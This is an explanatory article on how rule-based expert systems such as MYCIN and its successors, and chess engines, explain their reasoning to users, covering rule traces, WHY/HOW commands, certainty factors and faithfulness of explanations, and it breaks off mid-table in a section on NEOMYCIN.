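# How Expert Systems and Game-Playing Programs Explain Their Decisions and Discuss Them with Users

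## Rules, game search and what counts as an explanation

An expert system, or knowledge-based system, is a program that solves problems in a narrow field using explicitly written knowledge, which its builders usually take from human experts. An early example was MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on treating infections. A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go, where the best programs have long been stronger than any person. Users of both kinds of program often want a reason for a decision before acting on it. The part of an expert system that answers questions about its reasoning is called its explanation facility. A typical chess program has no such part and outputs only a move, a numerical score and a line of expected play.

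The reason for a decision can matter more than the decision itself. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what users want to know. One of them worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. A user who sees only the prediction can't tell whether the delay is due to bad weather, which they can do nothing about, or to something small that a phone call may fix.

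### Rules and the chain of goals

Many expert systems store their knowledge as production rules, which are if-then statements that let a program draw a conclusion when certain conditions hold. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes how MYCIN keeps its rules in a knowledge base and applies them with a separate inference mechanism, so an expert can read and correct a rule without changing the rest of the program.

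Take an invented adviser for owners of houseplants, with three rules:

- **Rule 1.** If the roots are rotting and the pot has no drainage hole, then the owner should repot the plant.
- **Rule 2.** If the soil is waterlogged and the leaves are yellow, then the roots are rotting.
- **Rule 3.** If the soil is still wet three days after watering, then the soil is waterlogged.

The program could use forward chaining, which starts from the facts the owner types in and applies every rule that fits. Backward chaining instead starts from a goal, finds the rules that could establish it, and treats their conditions as new goals. UT Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* reduces backward chaining to a short procedure. If the goal is already a known fact, the program stops. Otherwise, it looks for a rule that concludes the goal and tries to prove that rule's conditions. If there is no such rule, it asks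 the user.

Here the goal is to settle whether the owner should repot. Rule 1 could establish that, so the program needs to know whether the roots are rotting. Rule 2 could establish that, so it needs to know whether the soil is waterlogged, and this leads to Rule 3. No rule concludes anything about soil three days after watering, so the program puts its first question to the owner. Suppose that the owner answers yes to this and to the two questions that follow. The run then leaves this record:

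- Goal: should the owner repot? Rule 1 succeeded.
  - Goal: are the roots rotting? Rule 2 succeeded.
    - Goal: is the soil waterlogged? Rule 3 succeeded.
      - Goal: is the soil still wet after three days? The owner said yes.
    - Goal: are the leaves yellow? The owner said yes.
  - Goal: does the pot lack a drainage hole? The owner said yes.

This is a rule trace, a record of which rules the program tried, which succeeded and what they concluded. The trace is a by-product of running the program, and a few lines of code can turn each entry into English. If a rule had failed, the trace could also show which condition stopped it. Rules in working systems often include a number for the strength of the evidence. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a MYCIN rule that concludes with strength 0.8 that an organism is *Neisseria*, given two laboratory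 findings.

### Search, minimax and the evaluation function

A classical chess program, or engine, chooses its moves by looking ahead. Shannon described the method in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before any machine could use it well. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program has scored each of the nine resulting positions, with higher scores better for White.

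| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Black's best reply | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +3 | the second | +1 |
| B | +9, −2, −6 | the third | −6 |
| C | 0, −1, +2 | the second | −1 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the minimum of its row. White then plays A, because its minimum, +1, is the highest. This rule is called minimax. Move B could lead to the highest score in the table, +9, but Black has no reason to allow it. The line of best play by both sides, here A followed by Black's second reply, is called the principal variation.

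A chess program has to stop its search before the end of the game and score the positions where it stops, because there are too many variations to search them all. If it could search to the end, it would need only three scores, for a win, a draw and a loss. Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

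That something is the evaluation function, a calculation that gives a position a number saying how good it is for one side. Shannon's example takes White's count of each feature minus Black's, multiplies every difference by a weight and adds up the results:

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3m + p − 0.5w + 0.1a

Here k, q, r and p are the differences in kings, queens, rooks and pawns, and m is the difference in bishops and knights combined. The difference in doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, is w, and the difference in legal moves is a. If White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, and White has one more isolated pawn but five more legal moves, the sum is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +1. A position in which White is simply a pawn ahead also scores +1. The search compares only the totals, so the terms behind a score are lost by the time it reaches the top of the tree, unless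 the programmer has arranged to keep them.

Shannon called his smaller coefficients rough estimates and thought that any chess principle probably had counterexamples. He also warned that such a formula means little in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead for a single move. Later engines refined this design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, which multiplied handcrafted features such as pawn structure and king safety by tuned weights, added them up, and searched further wherever captures or checks were pending.

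Engines of this kind also skip any branch they can prove is worse than one already examined, a method called alpha-beta pruning. This limits what they can report afterwards. In the table, once A has scored +1, the −2 for Black's second reply to B is enough to reject B, so the search never reaches the −6. A user who asks how bad B is can learn only that it is no better than −2.

AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues introduced, replaces the handcrafted evaluation with a trained neural network. For each position, the network computes a probability for each move, which narrows the search to a few candidates, and an estimate of the game's expected result, which serves as the evaluation. The network's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them over many games that the program plays against itself, until its estimates come closer to the results of those games and its probabilities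 closer to the moves that the search selects. The search averages values over many simulated lines of play, whereas minimax takes strict minimums and maximums. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second in chess, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. The network's parameters aren't labelled like the terms in Shannon's formula, where a programmer can point to the part that penalises isolated pawns.

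### The questions a user may ask

"Why?" is a short word for several different requests. The table puts six of them to the plant adviser and to a chess engine.

| Kind of question | To the plant adviser | To the engine |
|---|---|---|
| What did the program do? | What did you decide about the roots? | Which move did you choose? |
| How did it reach the conclusion? | How do you know the roots are rotting? | Which line of play gave +1? |
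| Why did it ask for a fact? | Why does the wet soil matter? | (It asks the user nothing.) |
| Why is the rule sound? | Why does waterlogged soil rot roots? | Why is a knight worth three pawns? |
| Why this option and not that one? | Why repot instead of watering less? | Why A instead of B? |
| What would change the answer? | What if the pot had a drainage hole? | What if Black's rook stood elsewhere? |

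The plant adviser can answer the first three from its trace. It explains how it reached a conclusion by reading down to the conditions below, and why it asked for a fact by reading up to the goal that the fact serves. Scott and colleagues listed nine types of question for an explanation facility, all about what the program did or is about to do. They include how the program used a piece of information, why it failed to make a certain decision and how it will find something out.

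A trace shows that the program applied a rule, but not that the rule is sound. A justification is a reason that supports the rule itself. For example, waterlogged soil rots roots because roots need air, and water fills the gaps in the soil that would otherwise hold air. None of the three rules contains this fact, and the adviser gives the same advice without it.

A user who asks why the program chose one option instead of another is asking for a contrastive explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people normally want to know why one thing happened instead of another that they had in mind, which he calls the foil. A good answer can be short because it can leave out whatever the two cases share. In an example from *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a program has to explain why a bird in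 a picture is not a magpie. It needs to mention the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan, but it can omit the beak, feathers, wings and feet because both birds have them.

Rule-based programs can handle part of this simply. UT Austin's *Explanation* describes how EMYCIN, a tool for building expert systems, looks up the rules that would have produced the missing conclusion and reports the first condition that failed. This works only if such a rule exists. The plant adviser has no rule about watering less, so it cannot answer questions about it. A game engine can compare the scores, +1 and −6, and show the reply that refutes B. That answers the question, though a player may still want to know what is wrong with the position at the end of the line. Miller also found that people get more from a cause than from a probability or a statistical relationship, and that they expect one or two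 causes, rarely the complete set.

The question bank that Liao and colleagues compiled includes three kinds of questions about what would change the answer. In a "what if" question, the user names a change and asks for the result, so the program can often just run again with the new facts. A "how to be that" question requires the program to find a change, usually the smallest, that would produce a different answer. In a "how to still be this" question, the user asks how much the facts could change without changing the answer.

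### One answer or a conversation

Miller distinguishes an explanation as a product, which can be written down, from explanation as a social process, in which one party passes knowledge to another until the recipient has enough. An explanation facility may give one answer and stop, but the social process needs more than a good first answer.

He illustrates it with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of spiders, insects and other arthropods. A user asks why a picture counts as a spider and not a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. When the user asks how it knows the animal has eight legs, it highlights the legs it counted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and the program cites its training data, in which almost all the eight-legged animals were labelled "spider". The user objects that an octopus can have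 eight legs too, and the program replies that its only function is to classify arthropods.

The octopus question would make no sense as an opener, because it objects to something the program has already told the user. A program that kept no record of its answers could not connect the objection to what it had said. The third question moves from this picture to whether the rule is sound, and the answer reports a regularity in the data without giving a biological reason for it. Miller presents the exchange as idealised, and no working program produced it. But some users do want something like it. One practitioner interviewed by Liao and colleagues said that users want to ask "can you expand on what you just told me", and that their questions go from broad to very specific as trust grows.

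Scott and colleagues distinguish questions a user asks while the program is still working from those asked after it has printed its result. A program that takes in all its data at the start and runs to the end without pausing gives the user no chance to ask the first kind.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it and still be wrong about the program. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers had often conflated. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the decision, while a plausible one sounds convincing to its reader.

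Suppose a programmer attaches a text generator to a chess engine and trains it on thousands of masters' comments on moves. The engine puts a rook on an open file because, in its search, every reply loses Black a pawn. The generator prints that rooks belong on open files. Any club player would accept this, and Shannon listed the same maxim in 1950, but it played no part in the engine's choice, so the explanation is only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg use the same arrangement, a separate generator trained on human explanations, as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. They warn that a judge might read such a text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for the real basis of the prediction.

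An explanation can also be faithful but too long to read, as a printout of every position examined and its score would be for an engine that searches 70 million positions a second.

Tests with users do not show whether an explanation matches how the program decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words on which its answer supposedly depended. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights when to trust the answer, and so would do better with them than without them, but every highlight would misrepresent how the program decided. Asking people to rate the explanations does not help either, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the program's workings would not have needed it.

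Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. One test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. Another checks whether similar inputs with similar outputs receive similar explanations. Each test relies on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem because the verdicts can vary between tasks and models. The problem is hardest for large language models, which write fluent explanations of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes those explanations as plausible by default and suggests that training on human feedback may make faithful ones less likely. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation short of the full computation will ever be strictly faithful, since it has to leave something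 out. They would rather judge faithfulness by degree, so that a method might be faithful enough to rely on for one task or group of inputs but not for others.

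## MYCIN and the questions WHY and HOW

MYCIN built its explanations from the record of its own run, so they were largely faithful. Its intended users were hospital physicians treating serious bacterial infections. A laboratory can take a day or two to identify a bacterium, and physicians often have to choose drugs before then. MYCIN asked the physician a series of questions about the patient and the laboratory findings, then recommended a treatment. The physician could type WHY if a question seemed odd, or HOW to find out where a fact or conclusion came from.

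### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the program's first version, added a command called RULE that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the 1984 book on the project, describes how the team realised at its weekly meetings that the same rule in English would partly explain to a physician why MYCIN was asking a question. The team wrote English phrases for the parts of the rules, and by 1973 a user could type RULE after a question and read the current rule in English. This worked because MYCIN asked a question only when a rule needed the answer.

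In the same year Gorry, at MIT, published an essay that strongly influenced the Stanford team. His group had written a program that gave advice on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, a method that weighs the probability and value of each possible outcome. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought that experts could use and improve such a program only if it explained its reasons in terms a physician understands. It would have to identify the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that the expert could correct them. RULE showed only a single step and gave the user no way to follow the reasoning further, so it did not meet this requirement.

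Randall Davis extended the command in his thesis program, TEIRESIAS, which helped experts inspect MYCIN's rules and add new ones. He renamed it WHY and let the user repeat it, so that each WHY moved one step up the chain of goals. He also added HOW, which moved down the chain.

An earlier program had answered "why" in much the same way. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, moved blocks on a simulated table in response to typed English instructions. To put one block on another, it might first have to clear the second block, and to do that it might have to move a pyramid. SHRDLU kept these goals in a stack, each one serving the goal above it. If a user asked why it had moved the pyramid, it gave the next goal up, and if the user kept asking, it eventually answered that the user had told it to. SHRDLU's goals were mostly actions, whereas MYCIN's were facts to establish, linked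 by medical rules that experts had supplied.

### Rules the program could read

To print any rule in English, the program had to be able to read it. Scott and colleagues write that the team built every rule from a library of 60 primitives, which are small functions with fixed meanings. For example, SAME tests whether an attribute has a given value, and CONCLUDE records a conclusion. Each primitive has a template that lists its arguments in order. For CONCLUDE, these are the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the rule's conditions and the strength of the rule.

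The templates let the program fill an English phrase with the arguments and search the rules by content. To find every rule that might identify an organism as *Neisseria*, it searched the stored list of rules about identity for those with *Neisseria* in the value position. When an expert added a rule made of the usual primitives, nobody had to write a description of it.

The program also kept a rule trace in the form of a tree of goals, like the plant adviser's, which the team called the history tree. A part of one looks like this, in simplified form:

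- Goal: the identity of ORGANISM-1. Rule 003 succeeded.
  - Goal: the Gram stain of ORGANISM-1. The user answered question 11.
  - Goal: the category of ORGANISM-1. Rule 037 succeeded.
    - Goal: whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The user answered question 15.

Two components used the tree and the templates. The reasoning status checker handled WHY and HOW during a consultation. The general question answerer accepted questions in English during and after the consultation. Each component had a separate routine for each type of answer, and the programmers wrote into each routine the information it needed about how MYCIN applied its rules. As a result, almost any change to how MYCIN ran meant rewriting the explanation routines as well.

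### The consultation at question 15

Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation about a bacterium that a laboratory grew from a patient's blood. The program labels the bacterium ORGANISM-1. Question 15 is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY in response.

The program first prints how it has interpreted the question: why is it important to determine whether the patient acquired this infection in hospital? It answers that this will help determine the category of the organism, and prints Rule 037 with the conditions sorted into those already settled and those still open. The three settled conditions are that the organism is gram-negative (one of two possible results of a standard staining test) [1.1], rod-shaped [1.2], and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen [1.3]. The open condition is that the patient did *not*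 acquire the infection in hospital [1.4]. If that is true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also gives weak evidence (0.1) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The program prints this conclusion last because it is irrelevant to the current goal.

The physician types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. The program displays the reason, which is that the category is needed to determine the organism's identity, and prints Rule 003. The rule's first condition, that the blood culture came from a sterile source, is already established. The second is that the organism shares certain properties with at least one member of its category. If both conditions hold, there is strong evidence (0.9) that the organism is one of the matching members.

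Next, the physician goes down the tree, using HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established line 1.3, that the organism is facultative. The program answers that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism is facultative and 0.2 that it is anaerobic (grows without oxygen), so the program settled on facultative. The physician then uses HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the Gram stain. The program did not get this from a rule, so it replies "You said so" and cites question 11.

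A physician who disagrees with the direction of the consultation can now find the source of the disagreement. They may have mistyped the answer to question 11, or they may think that Rule 027 assigns too much certainty to its conclusion. Gorry had asked for this ability. MYCIN also prints how it interpreted each WHY, so a physician who meant something else can see at once that the program has answered a different question.

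Davis's chapter on TEIRESIAS describes how an expert could use the same commands to repair the rules. In his example, MYCIN lists *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a possible cause of a patient's infection, and the expert objects. The program prints the rule responsible, which applies only if the organism's category is unknown. The HOW command shows that two rules could have supplied the category but both failed, one because the patient had not acquired the infection in hospital. The expert decides that a rule is missing and starts to type it in. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so the example shows how the method works but not how often it would find a fault that nobody had planted.

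Some users would find a full chain of reasons tedious, particularly where a step is true by definition. One MYCIN rule, for example, only concludes that a gram-positive rod belongs in the category of gram-positive rods. Davis therefore let users add a number to WHY. TEIRESIAS measured the size of each step as −log(CF), where CF is the strength of the rule, so a definition with a strength of 1.0 had size zero and a weak rule had a large size. It then scaled the whole distance to the top goal to 10, so WHY 4 covered about two-fifths of it in one answer. If the answer was too compressed, the user could type EXPLAIN to get the missing steps. Davis considered the measure crude, partly because it treated two rules of equal strength as equally informative even when the user already knew one of them.

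### Questions in ordinary English

Shortliffe had taken a course in computational linguistics and knew he could not solve English understanding as one part of a thesis. On the advice of Kenneth Colby, whose program PARRY held typed conversations, he used keyword matching and relied on the small vocabulary of infectious disease. Carli Scott later expanded this into the general question answerer.

Suppose a user asks when the program decides that an organism is a contaminant, a bacterium that got into the sample by accident. The question answerer looks up each word in a dictionary of about 1,400 words and replaces it with a standard synonym. If a word is missing, it tries the word's root, using a method that Winograd had published. It then compares the result with about 50 patterns. The matching pattern shows that the user wants to see rules, and it separates what those rules should conclude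 from what they should use as conditions. The program treats the remaining words as clues to particular attributes, gives stronger clues higher scores, and chooses the attribute with the highest score, which here is the one for contamination. It lists the numbers of ten rules and offers to print any of them.

The program used the history tree to answer questions about a particular consultation. When a user asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*, the program answered that the only rule for that organism, Rule 033, required a round bacterium. The user could then ask why the organism was not round, and learn that it was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape. If a question contained a false assumption, the program answered according to the record. For example, if a user asked why it did not think the organism was *E. coli* when it had concluded that it was, the program explained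 how it had reached that conclusion.

MYCIN could also explain that it had skipped a rule to avoid circular reasoning. In one printed example, the identity of an organism depends on an earlier organism, which leads to a question about oxygen, then to the category, and then back to the identity. The program prints the whole loop on request.

MYCIN could not make simple comparisons. To find out whether two organisms had the same identity, the user had to ask about each one separately and compare the answers.

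### Certainty factors

The numbers attached to the rules are certainty factors, which MYCIN used to handle uncertain evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, describes how the team began with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, and gradually gave up treating the numbers as pure probabilities. One reason was practical. As *Major Lessons from This Work* explains, the team could not get as many separate numbers from its experts as a full calculation of probabilities and outcomes would have needed. Instead, it asked them how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew that the conditions of the rule were true. If the beliefs were probabilities, the answer for supporting evidence would be approximately

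CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h | e) is its probability afterwards. If the evidence raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the factor is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Put another way, the evidence has removed half of the remaining doubt.

When the conditions of a rule are themselves uncertain, the program multiplies the strength of the rule by the certainty of the conditions. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, their combined factor is

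x + y(1 − x)

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order makes no difference, and the total can never go above 1. Users could see the running total. When one asked how the program knew that an organism was *E. coli*, the answer listed three rules with the total after each: 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. By the formula, the second rule contributed a factor of about 0.15 and the third about 0.42.

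If the evidence for a condition came to less than 0.2, MYCIN treated the condition as unmet and did not ask about the rest of the rule. Two rules that each supported *Streptococcus* with a factor of 0.1 would give 0.19, so they could not put it on the list of possible causes alone. The team chose this threshold to keep consultations short. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes the value as arbitrary and reports that the team sometimes set a rule's factor with the threshold in mind. The factors also combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it, since missing a dangerous infection is worse than treating a harmless one. MYCIN's explanations correctly reported the factors it had used, but a physician who read 0.8 could not separate the two, so the number's medical meaning was unclear.

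*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed a more basic fault in the theory behind the factors. Their original definition was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them. For example, suppose that two findings each raise the probability of an infection from 0.2 to 0.6, and that they are independent of each other both in patients who have the infection and in patients who do not. By probability theory, the two together raise it to 0.9. Under the original definition, that corresponds to a factor of 0.875, but MYCIN's formula gives 0.75. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended belief networks, which resemble the older method but rest on probability theory. In practice, the fault seems to have done little harm to MYCIN's advice. The team varied the factors and found that the program did not depend on their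 exact values, so it mattered little whether an expert gave a rule 0.7 or 0.8.

### When a recap can explain

WHY and HOW rest on Davis's explicit assumption that a recap of what a program did can be an effective explanation if it has the right level of detail. In his chess example, a program that explained a move by reporting that it "picked the best choice" would reveal nothing about how it chose. A list of every processor operation would be equally useless, because it would have nothing to do with chess. A description at a level between these two, covering the search and the evaluation function, might help. The steps in the recap must also account for everything the program did.

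Davis also assumed that the user has some framework in which the steps make sense, which for MYCIN was the tree of goals. He had not tested whether physicians found this tree natural, but he had two reasons to expect that they would. Experts had written the rules to express their own knowledge, so each rule was about the size of a step a physician might take. Inferring B from A and "if A then B" is also familiar to everyone.

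Neither assumption is safe for a program that mainly calculates. If a program calculated the values in an electrical circuit, repeating its arithmetic would teach users little physics unless they could interpret each number themselves. Davis made the same criticism of a program that diagnoses by Bayes' theorem. However good its diagnoses were, he could not imagine what useful reply it might give a physician who interrupted it in the middle of a calculation. He concluded that builders had to plan for explanation when they chose the method of reasoning and could not add it to a finished program.

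MYCIN only partly met these conditions. Its developers had sometimes ordered the clauses of a rule so that the program would pursue certain facts first, but the program kept no record of this. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a start-up procedure that worked differently from the rest, and a user who typed WHY there could get a puzzling answer. The most serious gap was in the choice of drugs, which was what physicians consulted MYCIN for. When Davis wrote, much of the final choice was made by complicated LISP code that WHY and HOW could not explain, so MYCIN could explain why it suspected an organism better than why it had picked one combination of drugs over another.

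Davis admitted he had been tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where the program's behaviour was unimpressive. He decided against it and put accuracy before comprehensibility, because an expert could not use an inaccurate explanation to find errors in the rules.

### How good the advice was, and what physicians wanted

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reports a study first published in *JAMA* in 1979 that compared MYCIN with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from hospital records. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries used to run MYCIN. With MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.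 Eight specialists from other institutions judged them without knowing who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
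| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The best of the five specialists scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. Ten cases are too few to show that the program was better than the specialists, but they are good evidence that it was about as good. All the scores were low because the judges disagreed so much with one another. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges had done, and the other four rejected this because they would have added a second drug.

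The judges saw only prescriptions, so the study did not test the explanations. Yu and colleagues listed MYCIN's ability to justify its recommendations among the features that might help a practising physician, but left open whether physicians would accept the program. The team had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and stopped developing the infectious disease rules in 1978.

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, by Teach and Shortliffe, provides evidence that physicians wanted explanations. It reports a questionnaire completed by 146 physicians in connection with a Stanford course on medical computing in August 1980. Of these, 85 had registered for the course, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* mistakenly gives the number of physicians as 200. Only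 175 people completed the questionnaire, including 29 researchers and other nonphysicians.

The respondents rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the ability to explain decisions to physicians highest, at 1.42, followed by being portable and available at any time, at 1.14. The statement that a program should never make an incorrect diagnosis received −0.45. After the course, the average rating for all the statements rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but their order stayed the same.

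Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. Their survey supports this only indirectly, because it measured what physicians said they would want from programs that most had probably never used. More than half of the sample had also signed up for a course on the subject. The survey also doesn't show what kind of explanation the physicians had in mind. Some might have been satisfied with a rule in English, while others may have wanted the kind of reasons a colleague would give.

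### Where the answers fell short

In 1979 and 1980, members of the project held a small seminar on explanation and went through questions MYCIN had answered badly. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces the bad answers to a few causes.

Users asking MYCIN a question in English could not refer to what the program had said before. They could point to a numbered line with HOW, but in English they had to name the organism or culture in full each time. Later work on follow-up questions, such as the Program Enhancement Advisor, addressed this.

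The program could also misjudge what the user wanted to know. The team found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what patient information was available and what had come earlier in the discussion. In the clearest example, Davis pointed out that a physician who asked WHY might mean "why did you ask about that instead of something else?" or "why did you ask about that now?" MYCIN always took it to mean "which goal does this fact serve?" It printed this interpretation, so the physician could notice the misunderstanding but had no command for asking the other questions.

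The last problem was that the program did not contain the reasons behind its rules. One of Davis's examples is a rule by which a gram-negative, facultative rod that infects a patient in hospital is weak evidence for *Pseudomonas*. The reason is that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals, but MYCIN had no record of this and could not give it to a user who asked. Davis accepted that such questions have to stop somewhere, since a user could go on to ask why those bacteria are common in hospitals, but MYCIN could not answer even the first. An experienced physician could often supply the missing reason from memory, but a student new to the rule could not. William Clancey, another member of the team, later examined what the rules left out and built NEOMYCIN partly in response.

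## GUIDON, NEOMYCIN and the knowledge missing from the rules

Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and one of its simplest rules soon puzzled him. The rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under seven. He understood every word but could not see why the rule was correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay about it that April. He also wondered how anyone could call the program's work reasoning if MYCIN did not understand the rule either. The question became practical when he built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules.

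### A tutor built on MYCIN's rules

Clancey (1979) designed GUIDON to teach students the medical rules that experts had supplied. It was meant to discuss a case with a student, turn the rules into teaching material, keep a model of what the student knew and explain the expert's reasoning. Clancey stored the knowledge about teaching in about 200 tutoring rules, separate from the medical knowledge. This separation worked well. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, reports that it took about an hour to make the tutor work with the rules of SACON, which advises engineers on how to analyse a structure.

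GUIDON inferred what a student knew by comparing the student's answer with MYCIN's rules. In one case, a student suggested that a burned patient might be infected with *Pseudomonas*. In MYCIN's rules, the possible grounds for this were the burn, the patient's white blood cell count, and the fact that the infection began in hospital. The last two were also evidence for *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student had not mentioned, so GUIDON concluded that the student was relying on the burn.

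This method could go badly wrong if the student did not reason in MYCIN's order. In another session, a student proposed *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for that organism, although MYCIN had a rule by which an age between 15 and 55 supported *Neisseria*. MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave.

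GUIDON could not accept age as evidence whenever a rule mentioned it. Under Rule 535, *Diplococcus* or *E. coli* may be the cause if a patient with bacterial meningitis is over 17 and an alcoholic. The alcoholism is the evidence, while the age condition only stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule distinguishes the two kinds of condition.

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) writes that he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanation facility could help a student. He went through the program's roughly 400 rules to find out what a teacher would have to add.

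### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

The reason behind the tetracycline rule is a short chain of causes:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds to growing bone → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change to the body → do not prescribe it

The discolouration is permanent. The rule includes only the first and last steps of the chain. MYCIN can work without the steps in between because they are the same for every child.

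A physician needs those steps to know when to break the rule. If tetracycline is the only drug available and the infection may kill the child, discoloured teeth are the smaller harm. MYCIN could not make this comparison because its rule contained nothing about teeth.

How much of the chain an explanation should include is less obvious. Each step can be broken into smaller ones, and a full account of how the drug binds to bone soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth. Clancey thought this was because the explanation had reached a pattern they already knew, that of a drug causing an unwanted change in the body, such as nausea or diarrhoea. They don't need to be told why black teeth are unwanted.

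A false explanation can also help a student. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which reminded them that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research had discredited this account, but it was still a good way to remember the rule. It would be a poor guide to when the rule does not apply.

The tetracycline rule rests on a cause, but some of MYCIN's rules rest on something else. Clancey found four kinds of justification:

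- **Identification.** The rule classifies something by its properties. If an organism is a gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen, it may be *Bacteroides* (0.6).
- **Cause.** The rule relies on a process that leads from one thing to another. Usually an earlier problem causes a disease, but sometimes a disease causes a symptom.
- **World fact.** The rule uses common knowledge, for example that a male patient is not pregnant.
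- **Domain fact.** The rule follows from a medical definition. If a patient takes a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs it poorly, the patient has not received an adequate dose.

A definition, a property or a common fact usually only needs to be stated, but a causal rule needs some account of the process. Clancey wrote a small program that gave such an account for each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and produces symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, the program explained that alcoholics breathe secretions from the throat and mouth into their lungs, and that their defences against infection are weak. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that blood carries it from the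 lungs to the membranes around the brain.

Clancey wanted these steps stored alongside the diagnostic rules as justifications, rather than built into the rules themselves, even though the program could diagnose without them. Physicians cannot confirm every step directly. They often work out how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it, and then use the causal story to check that everything fits. A program that tried to establish each step in turn would diagnose slowly.

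### The steroids rule in four layers

Clancey's main example was Rule 543, which concerns corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune system. The rule has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, the organism may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). Clancey set out the knowledge around this rule in four layers:

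| Layer | Content for the steroids rule |
|---|---|
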